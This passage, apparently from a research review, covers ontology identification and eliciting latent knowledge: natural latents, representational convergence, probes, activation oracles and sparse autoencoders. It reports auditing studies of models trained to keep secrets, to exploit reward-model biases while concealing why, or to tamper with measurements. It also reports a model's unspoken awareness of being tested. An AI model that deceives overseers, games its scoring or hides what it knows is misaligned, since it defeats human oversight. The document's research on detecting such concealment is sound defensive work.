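3. So p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1. For each value of Λ, then, Λ′ has just one possible value.

Now suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that explains everything the two observations have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, however strange his model is, so a correct τ exists for that concept. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

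No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it again, and he could equally use X₂. Alice can therefore be sure that her latent is a function of his only if she can compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee may be worth little in practice, because the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the translation might be very complicated. If Bob's latent is the raw state of every molecule in X₁, for example, translating it into "temperature" means doing the physics from scratch.

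### When the conditions are only roughly true

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and Alice and Bob each see a different batch of 500 flips. For someone who knows the true bias, Alice's flips are no help in predicting Bob's, so the bias mediates exactly. But it is only approximately redundant, because an estimate from one batch has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022. Alice might get 0.59 and Bob 0.61.

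Alice and Bob could agree more often by rounding their estimates to the nearest tenth. They would then both get 0.6 about 95 per cent of the time, but the rounded number would no longer mediate exactly. If 63 per cent of Alice's flips are heads, the true bias is probably a little above 0.6, and she should expect slightly more than 60 per cent heads from Bob's flips.

The theorem still applies when errors of this kind are small. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about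 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

Exact natural latents rarely exist. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a random bit and a noisy copy of it, which is replaced by an unrelated random bit 1 per cent of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each of them separately.

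*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be when the two observations follow a joint normal distribution. If a concept explains everything that the observations have in common, an observer who sees only one of them will miss part of the concept. The missing part grows towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, and disappears only if they are identical. Similarly, in the coin example, seeing Bob's flips as well as her own would double Alice's data and reduce her standard error from 0.022 to 0.015. That is a gain of half a bit, and it would be the same if each of them had seen a million flips. This gap is unavoidable for a fully explanatory concept, but with this much data it would rarely matter to anyone using the coin. Observers can also shrink the gap by using a concept that explains slightly less. In one of the post's calculations,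 giving up 7 per cent of the explanation reduces the missing part by 40 per cent.

Differences between the agents' predictions can cause much larger mismatches between their concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the message arrives intact, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the entire message, but Bob's is empty because in his model the two ends of the channel have almost nothing in common. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view, even though their concepts differ by a million bits.

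Commenters questioned whether this is a fault, since a short paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers' concepts should then change a great deal. A realistic agent might also keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis. The post offers a partial fix, a way to construct natural latents that do carry over between similar models, but the error bound grows with the number of variables.

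In AI safety, an AI and a person will normally make different predictions, since an AI that knew only what people know would be of limited use. In the SmartVault example, the owner thinks the diamond is almost certainly present, while the predictor assigns that a very low probability. The theorem allows Alice and Bob to choose X₁ and X₂ from the parts of the world where they agree. It can therefore support a shared concept of a diamond in ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee that the two concepts still match during a hidden theft. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter also pointed out that people often care about things that can't be determined from ordinary sensors. Once a thief has hacked the camera, for instance, nobody can work out from the video whether the diamond is there, so the redundancy condition fails.

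### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts mostly converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Researchers have found many recognisable concepts in neural networks and have had some success merging separately trained networks into one.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They reported that more capable networks represent the same things in more similar ways. Researchers measure this similarity by giving two networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and comparing which items each network represents as alike. They can't compare activations number by number because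 networks differ in size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 pictures and their texts on 204 pairs of models, each made up of a vision model and a language model. They found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Wider networks use more numbers for each item, which leaves more room for chance resemblances. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

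To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If the real score were 0.5, this threshold were 0.4 and the maximum possible score were 1, the corrected score would be (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17. The table shows how closely three measures of similarity followed the capability of the language models.

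| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Correlation with capability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Whether each item has the same ten closest items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

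More capable networks therefore agree more about which items are closest to each other, but the evidence that their overall structure converges becomes much weaker. They don't agree on the distances between neighbours either. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models.

Their correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match across layers can remove the trend by itself, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what kind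 of sameness they mean. Two networks with enough dimensions can match almost trivially on a limited set of items if any linear transformation is allowed, but networks of different sizes will generally fail to match if distances have to be exactly the same.

It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Similar designs can evidently produce similar representations of the same text before any training. In the trained models, the similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computation that produces the answer. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

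Opinions of the overall evidence differ widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge with each other, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but accepts that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the similarity may be chance correlation and recommends studying what a representation does in the system that uses it.

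Agreement about neighbours is encouraging but rather weak evidence for translation. It suggests that two networks would both group pictures of diamonds with texts about diamonds, but it doesn't show that either can distinguish a diamond from a convincing picture of one, which the vault's owner needs. These networks also learned from pictures people took and texts people wrote, so they may share our concepts partly because people had already organised the data.

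### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its activations (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). This is some evidence that the game itself leads very different players to the same ideas.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that people did not already have, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did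 better when they tried new positions afterward.

AlphaZero therefore seems to have had concepts that were new to some of the best players in the world but that they could learn. This kind of mismatch is a gap in human vocabulary that people can fill by learning. But four players are a very small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. A more important limitation is that the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the experiment doesn't indicate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn.

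### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Some concepts may depend on what kind of mind is using them. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness, which may be much less natural for AIs than for people. People recognise a good joke partly because it makes them laugh, and an AI without similar reactions would have to recognise it some other way.

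One possible reply is that human minds are part of the world that AIs learn about. A language model has to predict what people find funny, and general facts about human humour could be a natural latent over large groups of people, much as general facts about dogs are over large groups of dogs. An AI could then learn the concept without having a human mind. But a concept learned this way may match ours only in familiar cases. The commenter worries more about how people will extend their values to new situations as they become wiser, which also seems to depend on how their minds work. Predicting people also doesn't require sharing their concepts. An AI with enough computing power could predict laughter by simulating the brain of everyone in the audience.

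Another commenter replied that developers may be unable to identify a concept in an AI even if the AI has it. An AI built more like a human mind might be more likely to have the concept of love, but its developers would still have to identify that concept in the AI.

Wentworth originally applied the hypothesis to the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. It could be true of all these even if AIs had no good counterpart for love, so the objection weakens his claim less than it may seem to. The objection is much more serious for a plan to have an AI optimise human values as a whole than for a plan to have it guard a diamond.

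Even concepts about lifeless matter may reflect the limits of human minds. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and another commenter on the update noted that nobody can explain intuitively why it doesn't freeze at −96°C. The answer depends on too many interactions between molecules for anyone to follow, so chemists run a simulation. A mind that could keep track of more of these interactions might have useful concepts for what people can only simulate.

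### What the theory still lacks

Wentworth describes natural latents as "a major foothold" but thinks much of the theory is still missing. He divides the remaining work into studying physical systems and studying minds, including neural networks.

Natural latents indicate what information a high-level description of a physical system must contain, but they give much less guidance on how to represent it. They might show which variables belong in a law about gases or electronic circuits without giving the law. They don't explain why so many technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines, or whether that format suits every natural abstraction. There is also no efficient method for reconstructing a realistic arrangement of the system's small parts from a high-level summary.

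Wentworth understands the networks less well. He wants to find laws for how training stores the structure of the environment in a network, and he wants them to be usable before researchers know what that structure is. Researchers could then examine a network trained on the real world and identify natural abstractions that nobody had thought of. By his account, no existing mathematics answers the central question. In 2025 he shifted his main focus from natural latents to finding the next piece of the theory, and he did not yet know what it would look like.

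Some readers are more pessimistic. One thinks Wentworth goes straight from a few examples to a general theory, and that the theory lumps together importantly different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another compares the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for a formula for a strong economy. Both complaints are about the mathematical description, so they don't count strongly against the claim that minds converge. Slow progress isn't strong evidence against the theory either, since few people work on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

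### Finding a shared concept inside a network

Even if the hypothesis is true and the vault's predictor has the concept of a diamond, the owner still has to find it among the numbers the network computes. Researchers usually start by guessing what kind of unit stands for a concept, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of possible activations, and they often find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. *The Plan − 2023 Version* attributes this to the guess, because people have to discover how a network divides up the world and can't choose it. Wentworth hopes to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect its search for plans towards that goal. For this he needs to know which structure in the network stands for a concept, and he needs a precise account of the human concept to compare it with.

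Even if Alice knows from the theorem about natural latents that her concept is some function of the AI's variables, she still has to find out which function. Wentworth and Lorell similarly note that two agents trying to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

Several natural concepts may also fit what she knows. A predictor that can forecast the video from a hacked camera probably represents the diamond, the picture on the screen and the owner's beliefs about the diamond. If the hypothesis is true, she has fewer candidates, but she still needs something besides her own labels to tell which one she has found.

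## Experiments on reading out what language models know

Only someone who already knows the right answer can score a translation. The vault's owner doesn't know it, so researchers practise on language models in cases where they do. Some fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly, or to keep a secret. Others build datasets in which some of the measurements are false. Both groups then try to recover the truth from the model and compare the result with the answer they already know.

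A method can succeed in three ways. It can find a concept that people already have, such as the word "moon" or the correctness of a sum. It can separate what the model takes to be true from what the model predicts a person would believe, which is the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. Or it can translate across a real ontology mismatch. Most of the experiments below test only for the first kind of success.

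### Probes and the search for truth without labels

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. Researchers choose the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples, such as statements labelled true or false. The probe does very little computation, so if it works, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify the property.

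It can still be unclear what the probe has found. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) trained probes on the activations of a video network to tell apart two ten-second bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. The probes were 100 per cent accurate from the first layer, where the network is very unlikely to have worked out whether the ball hit the pins. With only two clips, a probe can tell them apart by a difference in the background, and Chereddy describes it as a "fingerprint scanner".

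Labels also bring back the human simulator, because a probe that predicts what the labeller believes fits them at least as well as one that predicts the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one version is true, so a probe for truth should give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, and it should be confident about which is which. The method therefore looks for the probe that minimises

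(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that gives both versions 0.5 is consistent but doesn't distinguish between them, and has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

Other things besides truth are consistent in this way, including a human simulator's answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a probe with the lowest possible loss. In one experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the probes often picked up what Alice thought of the film instead of what the review said.

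Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more success using labels, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method closed 89% of the gap in accuracy between the model's answers to Bob and its answers to Alice. It closed 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers were usually best at reporting the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

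Experiments with these quirky models test whether a probe can separate the truth from one character's mistakes. But the researchers knew the right answer to every question, including the hard ones. A probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say could therefore have scored just as well, but it would fail in the vault when the tampering fooled everyone.

Measurement-tampering benchmarks are closer to the vault example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome has happened. A model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to tell, among cases where every measurement is positive, which outcomes are real and which result from tampering. Someone who saw only the measurements would believe all of them, so a detector that simulated this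 person would fail. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Of the older experiments, this one most directly tests the difference between a translator and a simulator, although people can still easily describe the outcomes.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while refusing to reveal it. There were three kinds of secret:

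- Each of 20 "Taboo" models, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" or "moon" but never says it. The word itself doesn't appear in the training data.
- Other Gemma models answer as if the user were of a particular gender, and deny knowing it when asked.
- A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B receives an extra instruction in an encoded form, follows it, and doesn't reveal it.

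The researchers compared two kinds of methods for extracting the secrets. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, which is all that outside auditors usually have. White-box methods also use the activations. One of these, the logit lens, takes activations from the middle of the network and converts them into words as if they came from the last layer. In the best black-box method, the auditor started the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. This presumably worked because the models had learned to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, but less so when writing the user's part.

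A secret word is an ordinary noun, and there is no observer with a mistaken belief about it whom the model could simulate. These models therefore test whether a method can find a familiar concept that the model won't mention. The test may be too easy, because training on one narrow task can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. To reduce this problem, general conversation made up 90 per cent of the training data for the Taboo and gender models.

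### Activation oracles

A probe answers one question, and someone has to train a new one for each concept. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations in plain English. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it is going to read. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations from a middle layer. They then give the oracle a question that begins with placeholders, one for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, they change its own activation h at each placeholder to

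h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|,

where v is the recorded activation and |h| is the length of h. This scales v to the same length as h before adding it, so that activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The oracle learned from about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions the original model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after the recorded ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

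The oracles nevertheless recovered 21 per cent of the Taboo words, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles did at least as well as the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the oracle only the activations for "My name is" followed by a name, and asked it for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. When asked directly, the models answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly, but did little better than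 chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

An oracle can also be right without detecting anything beyond the text the original model was reading. Much of its training consists of reconstructing nearby text, so it can work out roughly what the model was reading and answer from that. Researchers call this shortcut text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks in which the shortcut can't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them. For example, when they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They also couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user and then made up other reasons for it.

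An oracle can also take a shortcut by answering from its own knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Arya Jakkli tested an oracle on facts that Qwen, a Chinese model, tends to censor. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already knew the facts, and it gave them more readily when it received no activations. Training the oracle seems to have weakened the censorship. The oracle's correct answers were therefore not evidence that it had read the activations.

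Oracles also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. *Building better activation oracles* reports that oracles also give vague answers, which can be too general to be wrong. The paper also released AObench, a set of tests for comparing oracles.

### When the oracle comes from the model under suspicion

Karvonen and colleagues built all their oracles from copies of an ordinary model, then used them to read a secretive version of the same model. In practice an auditor may have only the suspect model, and would have to build the oracle from that. Two groups tried this in 2026, and both groups' oracles tended to miss what the auditor was looking for.

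Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, used the 20 Taboo models and small models fixated on either Italian food or military submarines. The table combines their main results. The figures for the food and submarine models are approximate. MINT Research measured them from the Fornasiere group's charts for *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*.

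| What the oracle had to find | Oracle trained on an ordinary model | Oracle trained on a model with a different secret or fixation | Oracle trained on a model with the same secret or fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word, Qwen | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Hidden word, Gemma, from prompts asking for a hint | 38.8% | 26.7% | 21.6% |
| Fixation on Italian food | about 65% | about 57% | about 19% |
| Fixation on submarines | about 69% | about 70% | about 3% |

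The Qwen figures are for models that were trained only on the Taboo word game and gave helpful hints. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse, and the differences were smaller. When Fornasiere and colleagues used prompts unrelated to the game, no oracle recovered any of the hidden words.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they offer as an intuition rather than a precise account. An activation consists, roughly, of a part that is always there and a part that depends on the current text. The oracle's training questions are all about the text, so it learns to describe the part that varies and ignore the constant part. If the oracle is trained on a model with a strong bias toward Italian food, every training example contains some trace of food, but the answer never mentions it. The oracle therefore learns to treat that trace as background, and it keeps ignoring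 it when it reads other models.

Like the model it reads, the oracle still seems to encode the word without reporting it. Bersia and Gaintseva could recover the word from the oracle's activations with a linear probe, and removing what the oracle's middle layers had learned in training partly restored the right answers. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model missed only "leaf". The oracles were usually confident when they failed, so an auditor would get no warning.

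The study's probes identified the hidden word in the original models almost perfectly, but their training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could have learned to recognise the model instead of the word. The ordinary oracle's 94 per cent is better evidence that the original models contained information about the word.

These experiments again involve only familiar concepts, and they show that a concept can be found without being reported. They are also a worst case, because each oracle's base model had the behaviour at full strength. An auditor with an early copy of the model, from before the behaviour was fully developed, might do better. But some behaviours develop gradually or appear early in training, so there may be no copy without them.

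### Turning activations into text and back

Another way to avoid human labels is to check whether a description contains enough information to rebuild what it describes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The reward depends on how close the reconstruction is.

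The researchers measure success by

1 − (reconstruction error)/(variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the reward requires the text to make sense to people, and the two models could in principle invent a code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the plain meaning of the words.

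They also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house".

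Their most interesting test involves a belief nobody had planted, the suspicion that it is being tested, which a model sometimes has but doesn't mention. The researchers couldn't look up what a model really believes about this, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief. Descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when a prompt was more realistic. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measurement in the expected direction. In 10 of 16 evaluations, signs of this awareness appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its answers. This is good evidence that the method finds something related to the belief, but it doesn't show how strongly the model holds it. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions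 revealed less awareness than the model's own words did.

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur at several points in the text are more reliable than those that appear once. This is a problem for the vault's owner, because she needs to know whether the diamond is gone, and the method is better at identifying a general theme such as robbery.

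Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit, in which an AI auditor had to discover that a model knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring. An earlier project had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers. The model had learned to exploit most of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. With the descriptions, the auditor sometimes succeeded without access to any of the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably made possible.

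The researchers had built their reader from the deceptive model itself, the same condition that made activation oracles fail. Since this is one model with one secret, it's hard to say whether the training method explains the different result. The result also depended on which layer they read, as a reader for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system behind them.

### Sparse autoencoders

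Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but they break activations into parts instead of describing them in sentences. One activation might consist of 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of, say, 65,536 directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is most active and try to name it, for example "chocolate in recipes". In principle this could reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

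Results on practical tasks have been disappointing. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that weren't in the training data (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

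In Anthropic's audit, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help either. They revealed features for particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Earlier auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented study, and failed with one whose training data didn't. The method may therefore miss a concept that is rare in the data, or one that the model learned by combining information from many documents. However, among the white-box methods that Cywiński and colleagues tried, it was the best at revealing the user's gender.

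DeepMind's test was about a concept people already have and can label, which is where a linear probe should be at its best. It gives a strong reason to prefer probes for that job. It is weaker evidence about concepts that nobody can label, because nobody could train the probe. (Whether such practical tasks are the right way to judge interpretability is a separate argument.)

### MechELK

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tools in a three-step method for making a model give answers it knows but doesn't state.

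1. It locates the layer that has the most influence on the answer, and picks out the sparse autoencoder features that differ most between the right answer and the wrong ones.
2. It strengthens and weakens each feature slightly, and keeps those that make the right answer more likely.
3. It adds the remaining features to the model's activations and lets the model answer again.

The researchers tested the method on common misconceptions, on quirky models, and on 400 scenarios in which a model might be concealing something. With Llama 3 8B, it got 82.3 per cent of the misconception questions right, compared with 74.2 per cent for contrast-consistent search and 68.4 per cent for a linear probe. On the concealment scenarios, the figures were 81.2, 67.3 and 62.1 per cent. The paper gives overall averages of 84.7, 78.5 and 75.6 per cent, but its detailed results average 83.4, 74.0 and 68.4 per cent.

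A more serious problem is that the method needs the right answer before it starts. The first two steps use that answer to choose the features, and the third pushes the model towards it. If the model gives the right answer, it may have known it already, or the push alone may have produced it. Researchers could test this by supplying a wrong answer and seeing how often the model gives that instead. The vault's owner couldn't use the method anyway, because she doesn't know whether the diamond is there.

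MechELK is therefore best understood as a way to study where a model stores answers that people already know. In 42 per cent of its failures, the knowledge was spread over several layers, and in 31 per cent, the sparse autoencoder had failed to capture it. A method designed to find each concept in one place will miss some concepts, even familiar ones.

### Describing the evaluator instead of reading the model

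In evaluation-conditioned training, the method Harris and colleagues used on addition problems, researchers tell the model how its evaluator is flawed and don't look at its activations. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, and stated the slant in each prompt. They then asked it for writing under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training.

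Before any training on the slanted examples, the model treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 82.0 per cent of cases. After training, the figure was 49.8 per cent without labels and 64.8 per cent with them, so the labels undid a little under half of the damage. Randomly shuffled labels gave 49.4 per cent, so the model must have used what the labels meant. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication, because the AI that did the grading was closely related to the one that had written the examples.

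The addition experiment is more directly about knowledge, because it tests whether a model will give its own answer instead of one that pleases the evaluator. But people could check every sum, so the experiment can't show whether a model asked to answer for a perfect evaluator would only simulate a very careful person. The method also uses only feedback about behaviour, so the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues still applies.

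### Why nobody has tested a real mismatch

None of these experiments required anyone to translate a concept that people lack. The secrets were English words, the beliefs were about tests and rewards, and the wrong answers were wrong by ordinary human standards. This is mostly because researchers need to know the right answer in advance to score the results, and they can only plant something they can describe.

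Researchers are also unlikely to come across a large mismatch between human and model concepts by accident in language models, because these models learn mainly from human writing. If trained networks tend to converge on similar concepts, large mismatches may be rare in other networks too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a similar assumption among those behind the labs' usual approach to alignment, that models learn "a fundamentally humanish ontology". The success of probes on familiar concepts gives this assumption some support, but it can't show what else a model represents.

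Methods that describe activations in English can also miss information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and their score measures how much is missing but not what. Some of it is probably noise, or detail that a longer text could include. Some might be information that the model uses but can't put into words, and the researchers are unsure whether their method would detect anything dangerous stored this way.

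The chess experiment with AlphaZero came closer, because its concepts were new to grandmasters, but it covered only concepts that could be taught.

Researchers could build a small artificial mismatch by training a network on the individual cells of the Game of Life and describing the same world to people only in terms of large moving objects. They would know the right translation because they had written the program, so they could test whether a method finds it. This would be a fair test of milder mismatches, such as the one between atoms and solid objects. The messy kind that most worried Christiano and colleagues is harder to test, because a researcher who could write down the correct translation would already have solved that case.

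The difference between a model's belief and its prediction of what a human would believe is easier to study, and researchers have begun to do so. They can set up tests in which tampered measurements would fool an imaginary observer but the experimenter knows the truth. These tests can't yet include tampering that would also fool the experimenter.

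## Whether safe AI requires ontology identification

Nobody has tested a translation method on a real mismatch, which would matter less if developers could build a safe AI without translation. Jenner argues that they can't do this for one important class of designs.

In these designs, the developers first get a model of human values, such as a utility function or a ranking of outcomes, and then build an AI that optimises according to that model. The first step produces U_human, but the AI can only optimise U_AI. Jenner points out that these functions have different type signatures (kinds of input and output). U_human takes states in the human ontology and U_AI takes states in the AI's, so the design needs the translation map τ to get from one to the other.

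A bookshop has the same difficulty if its price list gives titles and its till reads barcodes. The till can't use the list until someone supplies a table that matches barcodes with titles, and more accurate prices wouldn't help. Similarly, Jenner points out that even if psychology and brain scans revealed exactly what people prefer, the result would still be a function of human states. The problem also remains if the AI learns values while optimising them.

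The shop could instead write a new list that gives prices by barcode. It would then not need the table, but the new list would still depend on someone's idea of which barcode belonged to which book. RLHF on videos works like this. The reward model takes videos as input, and the AI can easily represent videos in its own terms, so nobody writes down τ. But people rate each video by what they believe it shows, so the reward model contains an implicit τ that maps a video to people's understanding of it, which is the same map the human simulator uses. Jenner's question about how a proposal deals with ontology identification is whether it has a better map than this one.

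### How much translation the argument requires

Almost any AI that maximises something has a translation in a trivial sense. For any U_AI, someone could define τ by matching each AI state with a human state of equal utility, if one exists. An AI that filled the world with paperclips would then count as optimising human values under a terrible translation. The claim that some translation occurs is therefore close to a tautology, and it becomes substantive only when it requires the translation to be accurate enough.

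Accurate enough can be much less than fully accurate. If the owner of the SmartVault doesn't care which shelf the diamond is on, a map that confuses two shelves does no harm. Nor does an error about a state that the AI can't bring about. Suppose τ is the correct map, τ′ is the map the AI uses, and R is the set of all states that its plans could lead to. The AI will choose as well as it would with the correct map if

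U_human(τ′(s)) = U_human(τ(s)) for every state s in R,

because expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, and both maps then give every plan the same score.

An AI that can only lock and unlock doors can't tamper with the camera, so the human simulator's map may be good enough for it. If its developers give it access to the camera's software, R grows to include hidden thefts, and the same map becomes dangerous even though the task hasn't changed.

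ARC was looking for a training strategy that would work for any AI, whatever its concepts. The type argument doesn't show that anyone needs something that ambitious, because a map that covered one AI, a few concepts and a limited range of outcomes would satisfy the argument.

### Describing the gap as human irrationality

A reply to Jenner questions whether translation is a separate problem at all. Researchers who study human irrationality often describe a person's behaviour as

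π_human = d_human(U_human),

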